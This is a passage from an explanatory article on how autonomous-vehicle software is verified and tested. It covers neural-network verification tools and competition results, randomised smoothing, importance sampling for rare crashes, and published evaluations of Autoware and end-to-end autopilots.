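
Suppose a positive output $y$ means "pedestrian", and $x$ is a change in brightness that can take any value from −1 to 1. Engineers want to prove that no such change makes the system miss the pedestrian. They cannot prove this by testing individual values of $x$, because there are infinitely many.

The simplest method is to pass the whole interval through the network. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3, and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between $1-2\times1=-1$ and 3. Since the lower bound is negative, the method fails to prove the property. The bound is not a counterexample either, because it combines the lowest $h_1$, which occurs at $x=-1$, with the highest $h_2$, which occurs at $x=1$, and no single input produces both.

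Splitting the problem removes this error. When $x$ is negative, $h_2$ is zero and the output is $y=x+2$. When $x$ is positive, $h_2$ equals $x$ and the output is $y=2-x$. In both cases the output is at least 1, so it is positive and the property holds.

A third method avoids the split by replacing the ReLU with a straight line that lies above it. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0,x)$ is never more than $(x+1)/2$. Hence

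$$y \ge (x+2) - 2\cdot\frac{x+1}{2} = 1,$$

which proves the property in one step. In larger networks these straight-line bounds are usually too loose to settle the question on their own, but computers can calculate them very quickly.

### Exact solvers

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that, given enough time, always gives a definite answer for ReLU networks. It searches for an input that violates a given property, and if there is none, the property is proved. Without the ReLUs, the problem would be a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex algorithm can solve. Reluplex extends simplex by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver fixes these mismatches as it searches and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary.

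The developers of Reluplex tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision and consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The solver handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. If the solver had to split every ReLU in one network, it would face $2^{300}$ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth in cases as the main obstacle to verifying larger networks.

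A better algorithm probably cannot remove the obstacle for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is easy to check, but a method that always finds one quickly would also make it possible to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether each variable can be set to "true" or "false" so that every clause in a list, such as "$a$ or $b$ or $c$", is true.

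Any 3-SAT problem can take the form of a ReLU network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The ReLU

$$\max(0,\,1-a-b-c)$$

is then 0 if at least one of the variables is true and 1 if all three are false. (For "not $a$", one writes $1-a$ instead of $a$.) Adding up one such ReLU per clause gives the number of clauses that are false, and a few more ReLUs reject inputs between 0 and 1. An input with a total of zero exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all 3-SAT problems.

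NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical cases are easier. The best current tools use branch and bound. They first look for a counterexample by adversarial search, then compute linear bounds for the entire input set. If the bounds are too loose, they split the set or one of the ReLUs and compute tighter bounds for each part. They continue until they have proved the property for every part, found a counterexample or run out of time.

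### What current tools can verify

An annual competition measures the progress of these tools. Its latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often around 100 seconds. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. Selected results for this tool are:

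| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Object detection, 52 × 52 pixels | reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs, up to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects under tiny camera movements | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
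| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Main track in total | | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

Some properties of ACAS Xu originally took days to check, and checks of others did not finish. Three tools now solve all 186 instances with a time limit of about two minutes per instance.

The 94% is less informative about driving. Almost a third of the instances concern one kind of very small network that classifies sentences, and the organisers of several image benchmarks removed the easiest cases or those with obvious counterexamples. Network size alone does not determine the difficulty. All 18 instances for the 138-million-number network were solved, but some allow changes to only a single pixel. The object detector comes closest to a car's perception system, but its images have 2,704 pixels,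 compared with a million or more from an ordinary camera. Its developers also replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one to make verification easier.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them less accurate. One of the networks behind the competition's hardest benchmark sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets 85.4% of the test images right. For 60.3% of them, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays right if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. It ran out of time on another 14.3%. When the developers trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of 8 steps, its ordinary accuracy was 57.7% and its certified accuracy was 34.6%.

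Certified accuracy is itself a statistical result. The tool gives a proven result for each of 10,000 test images, but the share of new images for which such a proof would succeed is an estimate from that sample. Engineers would again need 3 million images to show that the proof fails for fewer than one image in a million.

The verification tools also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote largely with an AI coding assistant in two months, had none. On a benchmark of small image-processing transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN managed only 123. ACT received full points because nobody produced a counterexample, but the lack of one is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. Many verification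 methods also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real computer rounds every result, so cases very close to the limit can come out differently. The organisers hope eventually to require every positive answer to include a proof that a separate program could check.

### Randomised smoothing

Exact methods become slow for large networks, so some researchers settle for a probabilistic certificate. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added random noise to many copies of an image and classified each copy with the network. The "smoothed" classifier returns the most common class. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a class with a large majority must remain the most common.

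If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading class has a probability of at least $p$, the answer cannot change within a distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=84\%$, the radius $R$ is about 0.5. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.5 allows one colour value to change by half its range, or all 150,528 values of a typical test photograph to change by about a third of one step out of 255.

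The formula is a mathematical theorem, but the program has to estimate $p$ by running the network on random copies, so the certificate holds only at some confidence level. Even if all $n$ copies give the same answer, the rule of three guarantees only that $p$ is at least $1-3/n$ at 95% confidence. The largest certified radius is then $2.7\sigma$ with 1,000 copies and only $4.0\sigma$ with 100,000. If engineers issue a million certificates at 99.9% confidence each, up to a thousand of them may be wrong.

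Cohen and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where no other certified defence had worked at the time. They achieved a certified accuracy of 49% for changes smaller than 0.5. That figure is useful for comparing classifiers, but it is not the worst-case guarantee that a proof would give.

### Pixel changes and road situations

A guarantee for a driving system would have to cover road situations. Engineers can specify the situations that ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, must handle because its five inputs are physical quantities such as distances, angles and speeds. They can write down a region of these quantities and the advice the network should give there. A pedestrian detector works from camera images, and Bottou pointed out that categories such as "pedestrian" have no formal definition, so nobody can write down the set of images in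 which the detector must find one.

Researchers start with a labelled image and allow small changes to its pixels, for example up to 2 steps out of 255. This defines a set of images exactly, but the set poorly matches what a car encounters on the road. When a pedestrian takes a step or rain starts to fall, many pixels change by far more than the limit, while most images in the set contain noise patterns that no camera would produce. The proof also depends on the starting image. If the detector misses a pedestrian there, a tool may be able to prove that it still misses her under every permitted change.

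Physical changes, such as camera movement, are more relevant, but so far tools can prove results only for tiny ones. In the indoor-object benchmark, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A car travelling at 20 m/s and recording ten frames a second moves two metres between frames, about 200,000 times as far as the benchmark camera.

Another benchmark in the competition uses a generator, a network trained to produce images from a few numbers, to draw the view of a car ahead at a given distance. One of its five inputs is the distance, and the other four vary the surroundings. The generator is connected to a second network that estimates the distance from the image. A tool can try to prove that the estimate is accurate for every image the generator produces within some range of inputs. The winning tool proved 8 of these 21 instances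 and refuted 12, with images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. Such a proof is much closer to a statement about roads than a proof about pixel changes is. But it covers only images that the generator can draw, and engineers would need real recordings to find out how often a road looks different.

Refutations are more useful at present. The tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 traffic-sign instances, although two of the three networks were over 95% accurate on German signs. Each counterexample is a specific image that the network gets wrong, and engineers can confirm the error by running the network on it. They need other evidence to find out how often similar images occur on the road.

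### The failure rate that remains

The contribution of a proof to the overall failure rate follows from a short calculation. Let $F$ be a failure during some mile of driving, and let $A$ mean that all the assumptions of the proof hold during that mile. Then

$$P(F) = P(F \text{ and not } A) + P(F \text{ and } A) \le P(\text{not } A) + P(F \text{ and } A).$$

The total failure probability is at most the probability that the proof's assumptions fail plus the probability that the system fails while they hold. A complete proof reduces the second term to zero. As with any guarantee over a set of cases, engineers must still estimate statistically the share of driving that falls outside the set.

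When the proofs cover only pixel changes around test images, practically every new camera image lies outside all the verified sets, so $P(\text{not } A)$ is close to 1 and the bound on the failure rate is close to 100%.

RSS does much better, because its assumptions hold most of the time. If one of them fails in one mile out of 100,000, the bound allows 1,000 failures per 100 million miles, more than five times the police-reported crash rate. The actual number would be much lower, since a broken assumption usually does not lead to a crash. In the worked example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that responds as badly as RSS allows hits it at 14 miles per hour. If the rear car does not accelerate while it reacts and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops with about 20 metres to spare. The braking assumption fails more seriously if the front car hits a stationary lorry and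 stops almost instantly. In the worst case, the rear car would then hit it at about 32 miles per hour.

If one breach in a thousand were fatal, the 1,000 breaches would cause one death per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. Engineers could show that breaches are this rare by testing the system for 300,000 miles without one, while testing the death rate directly takes 275 million miles. But they would also have to justify the figure of one in a thousand, which may be far too low for some breaches, such as failing to see a pedestrian.

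They would also have to notice every kind of breach, including those that nobody wrote down. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, gives the example of a comet hitting the road. The safety rule for following another car assumes that this does not happen, because nobody would hold the car responsible if it did. Lost cargo, worn tyres and cars that roll backwards affect the failure rate more than comets, which hardly affect it.

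### Confining the tests to perception

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answered the statistical objection by arguing that RSS removes planning errors, so developers mainly still need to test perception, which they can do offline with recordings. In a footnote, they admitted that the car's own decisions can affect what its cameras see, and suggested adding artificial variations to the data. They estimated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to meet their target of one death per billion hours.

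The part about planning is convincing because the induction holds for every journey in which the assumptions are true, however rare the combination of events. No amount of driving could establish that. If a monitor enforces the rules, the proof also holds when developers replace the planner, so they avoid much of the retesting that makes mileage expensive. Data about the assumptions can also be reused. How hard other people brake is a fact about traffic, so developers can measure it from any car and need not measure it again for each release, unless the new software drives so differently that people react to it in new ways.

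The estimate of 100,000 hours is much more doubtful, because it assumes that redundant sensing subsystems fail almost independently. Perception errors also directly affect the calculated safe distance. In the worked example, a system that measures the front car's speed as 21 m/s when the true speed is 20 accepts a gap that is 2.6 metres too short. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but they have to measure how large the errors get. A car controlled by a single network that plans directly from images needs extra software to supply the monitor with positions and speeds.

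The guarantee also covers only crashes that the car causes, while the human benchmark includes every crash. A car that brakes abruptly but correctly may never break an RSS rule, yet other drivers may run into it more often than they run into human-driven cars. The proof does not limit the number of such crashes, so developers have to count them in traffic.

Even with a proof about planning, developers would need 3 million encounters to show that the pedestrian detector in the earlier cost estimate has a miss rate below one in a million. But the proof would let them skip repeating that test for releases in which they change only the planner.

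## How simulation finds rare failures and estimates their frequency

In a simulator, engineers control what the other road users do. They can make a driver cut in sharply a thousand times without waiting for it to happen on the road or hurting anyone. Some engineers use simulation to look for failures they can fix, and others use it to estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary traffic. A method that is very good at finding failures may provide no information about how often they would occur.

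### Searching for failures

Adversarial search uses optimisation to find cases where the driving system fails. Suppose three numbers describe a scene in which another car cuts in: its distance, its speed and how hard it then brakes. A program simulates some random combinations and records how close the two cars came in each. It keeps the closest calls, changes their numbers slightly and simulates them again. After enough rounds, some of the near misses usually become collisions. When the other car's action must be set several times a second, there are too many numbers to search this way, so researchers often train the other car by reinforcement learning, with a reward for causing a crash.

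A search of this kind may return implausible crashes, such as one in which three drivers swerve at the same instant. Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most likely way to crash by subtracting a penalty from the score for each improbable action. A crash that needs two actions with a probability of 1 in 100 each then scores better than one that needs a single action with a probability of 1 in a billion.

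Even finding the most likely crash does not give the crash rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to crash. If a million different sequences of events end in a crash, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of occurring on a given trip, the car crashes about once in a million trips, a million times as often as any one sequence occurs. The number of crashes found does not measure the rate either, because a search that runs twice as long may find twice as many crashes with the same car.

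Search is still far better than random testing at showing that a failure exists. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early controlled study, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared the two on a simulated racing car and walking robot. Random testing could miss failures entirely, in some cases even when it used as much computing as training had. The finished system failed too rarely to guide a search, so the team learned where to look from earlier, weaker versions, which failed more often. This method found failures in minutes to hours instead of days. The team also used the results to estimate failure rates, which required the weighting explained below.

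### Whose fault a simulated crash is

Many of the crashes that search programs find are of little use to engineers. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects several reviews of such crashes. Of 192 accidents found by a program called AV-Fuzzer, 151 were the fault of the other vehicles. Another method placed the other cars at random and moved them at constant speed, and those cars were at fault in all 1,109 accidents. A third program, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The rest repeated those four with changes that didn't affect the car's task.

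A newer approach searches for crashes that a good driver would have avoided. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared each simulated crash with what a "careful and competent" driver, a standard from a United Nations regulation, would have done in the same situation. According to their main driver model, 88.7% of the crashes were avoidable, about twice the share for the best earlier method they tested.

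The percentage of crashes judged avoidable depends on the model of a good driver. For the same crashes, it was 79.7% with a Japanese model and 97.1% with the RSS rules, and all three models agreed that the crash was avoidable in 73.8% of cases. The percentage also fell to 57.5% when the researchers moved the search program from city streets to roundabouts without retraining it. These figures describe how useful the search results are, and a car with a very low crash rate could produce the same figures as a dangerous one.

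### How importance sampling recovers the rate

Importance sampling makes it possible to test mostly dangerous cases and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of case $x$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. As before, $\ell(f,x)$ is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\ell(f,x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\ell(f,x).$$

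The two sides are equal because $q(x)$ cancels. The right-hand side, however, is an average over test cases drawn from $q$, in which a failure counts as $P(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. This weight is the likelihood ratio. If the test makes a case 1,000 times more common than it is on the road, each failure in that case counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate from $n$ tests is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\ell(f,x_i).$$

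The estimated failure rate is unbiased as long as every case that can cause a failure has some chance of appearing. This means the estimate would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole test.

Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is a sharp cut-in, that the system fails in 1% of sharp cut-ins, and that it never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is then one in a million encounters. By the rule $n = 100/p$, estimating this rate by random testing takes 100 million encounters. If the engineers instead make half of the tests sharp cut-ins, each failure has a weight of

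$$\frac{0.0001}{0.5} = 0.0002.$$

In 20,000 tests, they can expect 10,000 sharp cut-ins and 100 failures. The estimated failure rate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 20{,}000$, or one in a million, which matches the true rate. The 100 failures give the same precision as before with 5,000 times fewer tests.

### What a badly chosen distribution does

The method is much less reliable when the engineers have overlooked a danger. Suppose the system also fails in 1% of encounters with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, and these are also one in 10,000 encounters. The true failure rate is then two in a million. The table compares four ways to choose 20,000 tests. Variance measures how widely the estimates would scatter if the engineers repeated the whole process many times.

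| Mix of tests | Variance compared with random testing | Most likely estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | the same | 0 |
| Half sharp cut-ins, half hidden pedestrians | 5,000 times lower | 2 in a million |
| Half sharp cut-ins, half ordinary traffic | about the same | 1 in a million |
| Half sharp cut-ins, with hidden pedestrians reduced to one test in a million | 50 times higher | 1 in a million |

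In the third row, the engineers see about 100 failures, all from sharp cut-ins, and calculate a margin of error of about 20%. But their estimate is only half the true rate because it misses failures caused by hidden pedestrians. There is a 1% chance that the 20,000 tests include at least one such failure. A single one would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate to 101 in a million, about 50 times the true rate. The estimate is right on average because these rare, large overestimates offset the usual underestimates. In the bottom row, the chance of seeing a pedestrian failure is only 0.02%, but a single one would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about 5,000 in a million.

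Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warned in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate when its sample misses some failures. The usual statistical checks may not reveal the underestimate, because they use the same sample. Classical importance sampling avoids the problem by locating the failures mathematically, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

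One solution is to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. A neural network learns from simulated cases to mark out a region that contains all the failures, and importance sampling then estimates how often traffic enters that region. If the network has learned badly, the region is larger than necessary and the limit is too high, but still valid. The guarantee that the region contains every failure assumes, roughly, that a failing case still fails when it becomes more extreme. Tests of actual driving software give reasons to doubt this assumption.

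Another method, subset simulation, splits a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. If one trip in 100 brings two cars within five metres of each other at speed, one in 100 of those brings them within one metre, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash, the crash rate is one in a million trips. Engineers can estimate each of the three steps from a few thousand simulations if they can restart the simulator from the close calls. This method also works badly for crashes that are not preceded by a near miss.

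### From short scenes to whole trips

A sharp cut-in lasts a few seconds and involves one other car. Over a whole trip, many road users act many times, and the weight becomes a product over all the time steps:

$$\frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}.$$

Here $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$ and $u_k$ is what the other road users do next. The starting situation has the same probability in both distributions, so it cancels. If the changed behaviour raises the average squared weight by 5% per step, that average is about 17,000 times higher after 200 steps. A few trips with very large weights then dominate the estimate. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives this as the reason most earlier uses of importance sampling in driving covered only short scenes with few road users.

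*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) tested a complete driving system, including its deep-learning perception, on a simulated motorway. The other cars followed models of human driving, and the program repeatedly shifted the sampling distribution towards the dangerous cases it had found. This method was 2 to 20 times faster than random simulation.

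Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) sped up testing by several orders of magnitude in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, also on a simulated motorway. They changed the other cars' behaviour only at a few dangerous moments and let them drive normally the rest of the time. At the normal steps, $P$ and $q$ are equal and the ratio is 1, so the weights do not become extreme however long the trip lasts.

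These speed-ups are hard to compare because importance sampling saves more when failures are rarer. The same method can give a much larger speed-up with a good driving system than with a poor one.

### The curse of rarity

Researchers would like to train neural networks to control the other cars and choose the dangerous moments well. Rare events make this training difficult, a problem Liu and Feng called the curse of rarity. Each training step relies on an average over many examples, but in traffic perhaps one moment in a million has any bearing on a crash. The other moments contribute nothing on average, but each adds random noise that helps hide the useful signal.

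Let $X$ be the contribution of one example to this average and $\rho$ the share of examples that matter. If one replaces the contribution of every other example with zero, the expected result does not change, because those contributions average to zero anyway. But the noise falls. Liu and Feng proved that the variance falls by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho},$$

which is a million if one moment in a million matters. The proof assumes that the typical size of $X^2$ is the same for ordinary and critical moments. They thought this plausible at the start of training, when the network's random starting values largely determine $X$. Later on the gain may be smaller.

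Engineers also have to decide which moments matter. Liu and Feng pointed out that a network needs near misses as well as crashes, because it has to learn to tell the two apart. Even in a recording of a crash, the first minute may be irrelevant.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea. The researchers removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. From this shortened record, the cars around the test vehicle learned which dangerous manoeuvres to make and when. The researchers then tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks with simulated traffic around it. They reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in ordinary simulated traffic. At a crash rate of three per million miles, the rule $n = 100/p$ requires 33 million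 miles, and a speed-up of 1,000 would reduce this to 33,000.

### The case for probabilistic assessment

The same research group, based mainly at the University of Michigan, has since proposed a complete test that an outside organisation could run without access to a car's software. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued that testing should move from deterministic to probabilistic assessment. Crash tests and tests of automatic emergency braking check whether a feature works in a few fixed situations. The group considers this insufficient for driverless cars because a deep-learning system may behave differently in two runs of the same scenario, and because society needs an overall crash rate to judge whether the cars do more good than harm.

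The need for a crash rate is the more convincing reason. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so differences between runs often come from timing, sensor noise or the simulator. But traffic is random, so even a car that always responded the same way to the same situation would have a crash rate, and that rate couldn't be determined from a list of passed scenarios.

Half of the group's proposal still used fixed scenarios. The group argued that a car should first pass tests of ordinary driving tasks, citing a study in which over 90% of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. In the Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving licence test, a car fails if it collides in any scenario. The Driving Intelligence Test then estimates its crash rate over whole trips.

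### Autoware's results in the competency test

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the procedure on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Its operational design domain was city driving at up to 30 miles per hour, by day and in dry weather.

For each of 14 tasks, the researchers chose test cases according to how hard the car would have to brake. For cut-ins, they used 11,701 examples from recorded traffic to learn how hard human drivers brake. They left out cases in which the car hardly has to react and cases in which nobody could avoid a crash. They sampled the hardest of the remaining cases most densely and ran each case three times.

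| Task | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 0% |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to an oncoming car in its lane | 51 | 71% |
| Respond to a left-turning car | 99 | 56% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Respond to a right-turning car | 72 | 3% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32% |
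| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Respond to a pedestrian on a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Respond to a car entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Pass a stopped car that partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% |
| Obey a traffic light | 40 | 0% |

Autoware passed six of the 14 tasks. It collided in 511 of 2,349 runs (22%), but this figure does not estimate its crash rate in ordinary driving, because the researchers chose how many difficult cases to include.

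The failures are more serious than they look because the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of every road user. Even with this information, Autoware hit a pedestrian away from the crosswalk in 79% of the runs. A system that also had to find the pedestrian in camera images would have had more ways to fail.

Autoware also drove poorly in some of the runs it passed. It overreacted to 81% of the cut-ins, and in 71% of the crosswalk runs it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had left. Liu and colleagues pointed out that unexpected or excessive braking can cause rear-end crashes, which a test with a single other road user cannot show.

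### A crash rate a thousand times the human one

In the statistical test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps through a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test site, which has six traffic-light junctions and three roundabouts. At each step, the program calculated, for every nearby car, the probability that a human driver would make a particular manoeuvre and the probability that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It multiplied the two, picked the car with the highest result and made that car's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The other cars drove normally. The laps took 936 hours on several cloud computers.

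After weighting, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, or one crash every 330 miles. The rate for human drivers in Michigan was 3.00 per million miles, about a thousand times lower. Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about the driverless taxis in use today.

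It is also a weak test of importance sampling. At one crash every 330 miles, 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce 100 crashes, and any research group with a few computers can run that many. The method becomes valuable for a car about as safe as a human driver, for which ordinary simulation would need 33 million miles to reach the same precision. A more demanding check would compare the weighted estimate for such a car with an ordinary simulation of that length.

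The individual failures were probably more useful to the developers than the rate. In one roundabout, Autoware got stuck after another car intruded slightly on its path, but only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The Autoware team fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was approaching a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights. In several crashes, Autoware had the right of way and did not slow down for a driver who was clearly not going to stop.

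The method chooses the dangerous car using a model of how a human driver would respond in Autoware's place, so the test concentrates on situations that are dangerous for human drivers. A fault that human drivers do not share, such as freezing in a roundabout, turns up only if ordinary driving in the simulator happens to trigger it. If such a fault caused rare crashes, the estimate could be too low, as in the example of the hidden pedestrian.

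### Testing only the hardest cases

Li, Joseph Sifakis and colleagues are sceptical of statistical tests. Like Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, they object that miles without conflicts prove little. A car can also pass a test by luck. For example, if two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed, and the danger zone extends five metres to either side of the merge point, they miss each other whenever their distances from it differ by more than ten metres, even if the car being tested ignores the other completely.

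Instead, they calculate the hardest case that the car can still handle. Suppose the car is waiting to join a main road with a speed limit of 15 m/s and needs four seconds to reach the merge point. In the worst case that the rules allow, another car approaches on the main road at the speed limit, so it must be at least $15 \times 4 = 60$ metres away. A third vehicle is stopped beyond the merge point. If the car reaches the merge point at 6 m/s and needs five metres to stop, the stopped vehicle must be at least five metres past that point. At exactly these distances, the car can just merge safely, so a crash is its own fault.

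If a car that passes one case also passes every easier one, a few tests cover an infinite number of cases. This property, which Li and colleagues called rationality, would bring testing close to a worst-case guarantee. They checked eight open autopilots for it. Four consist of separate modules, and four are end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network largely controls the car from sensor data to steering. Five of the eight failed easier cases after passing harder ones. Among the four end-to-end systems, this happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of the cases in the affected scenario types. In other work they cited, an autopilot could pass a case and then fail it when the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map.

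All eight autopilots had serious problems anyway. Autoware was unsafe in 61% of cases where it had to cross a road with priority, and it never completed the lane change. The most common failures occurred around the point where a car should switch from waiting to going, because the autopilots overestimated how quickly they could get across.

### What the four-autopilot comparison adds

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) studied the end-to-end systems in more detail and compared this kind of testing with the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking that gives each system an average score over many simulated routes. One system, InterFuser, had the highest score on all four sets of routes, between 55.8 and 79.5 out of 100, but in the critical cases it was often unsafe at junctions with a yield sign.

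The comparison also showed that critical testing can miss basic failures because it includes only difficult decisions. InterFuser and another system, MILE, did well in the hardest traffic-light cases, in which a car must decide whether it can clear the junction before the lights change. On closer inspection, the researchers found that both systems simply drove through red lights.

Each case ran five times, and the results often differed. One merging case produced four different outcomes, including accidents and a safe merge. Li and colleagues traced part of this variation to the Carla simulator, which can send a car different sensor data for the same traffic situation.

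This affects the finding about rationality. In one set of merging tests, InterFuser crashed in one run out of five in each of four cases that were easier than ones it had passed. A small random chance of crashing in every case, easy or hard, would produce much the same results. Five runs are too few to tell, since a car that crashes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of completing five runs without crashing. For a system like this, "passing a case" has no clear meaning without a failure rate, which supports the demand for probabilistic assessment.

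The findings are nevertheless a problem for the Michigan competency test. Its confidence calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and Li and colleagues found autopilots for which this is doubtful. The statistical driving test does not need this assumption, because it samples cases in proportion to known probabilities and counts the outcomes.

The two groups also disagree about which crashes to count. If a driver ignores a stop sign and hits the car under test, the Michigan group counts the crash, but Li and colleagues would not consider it a failure of the car. An engineer looking for faults can reasonably leave out unavoidable crashes, and a search program that causes them wastes time. But a comparison with human drivers has to include crashes that others cause, as the human benchmark does. A careful driver can also prevent some of these crashes.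 Li and colleagues called for evaluations that combine statistical and case-by-case methods.

### How closely the simulation matches the road

Importance sampling is unbiased only with respect to the simulated traffic. In the earlier example, sharp cut-ins made up one encounter in 10,000. If they are twice as common in the city where the car will drive, the true failure rate from cut-ins is two in a million. The simulator will still estimate one in a million, and more runs will reduce the random error in that estimate without correcting the bias.

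The Michigan group tried to match its simulated traffic to real crash records. Each simulated driver sometimes briefly overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles, which leads to crashes. The group adjusted how often different kinds of mistake occur until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the real one. Liu and colleagues reported 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulation and 3.00 in Michigan's records, a difference of about 2%. The types of crash were also similar to those in Ann Arbor.

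The researchers had tuned the simulation to crash data, which makes this agreement less impressive. A stronger test would be to predict another city's crash rate without further tuning. The match also concerns crashes between human drivers, so it provides no evidence that simulated people react realistically to an automated car that brakes for no apparent reason or waits several seconds at an empty crosswalk.

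The researchers also tested real cars at Mcity. A Tesla using the company's supervised driving system passed all ten tests with a robotic dummy car and a dummy child. Even if the test cases had been drawn at random from one set, ten passes would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 26%. A Lincoln equipped with Autoware drove several laps among simulated cars and had various crashes, as it had in the simulator. The team described this as a demonstration, and several laps cannot confirm a crash rate. The Lincoln received the exact positions of the other cars, so the track test did not cover perception either.

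To include perception, a simulator has to produce realistic camera and lidar data. One possible solution is a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to generate what happens next, either as video or as the movements of road users. Liu and colleagues considered world models promising for simulating both sensor data and human behaviour, but regarded simulating human behaviour accurately over long periods as an unsolved problem. The curse of rarity also applies to world models. If a dangerous manoeuvre occurs once in a million situations and the model's probability for it is too high by only one in 100,000, the simulated drivers make it 11 times too often. An error of this size would barely change the usual measures of how well a model predicts video, such as the loss in the 2026 scaling study of driving videos.

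Checking a simulated crash rate to within 20% takes about 96 real crashes, which is 32 million miles of driving at Michigan's rate for human traffic. Police records already cover far more human driving than that, but automated cars with the same crash rate would first have to drive that distance to provide the data.

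## What the records of driverless fleets show and miss

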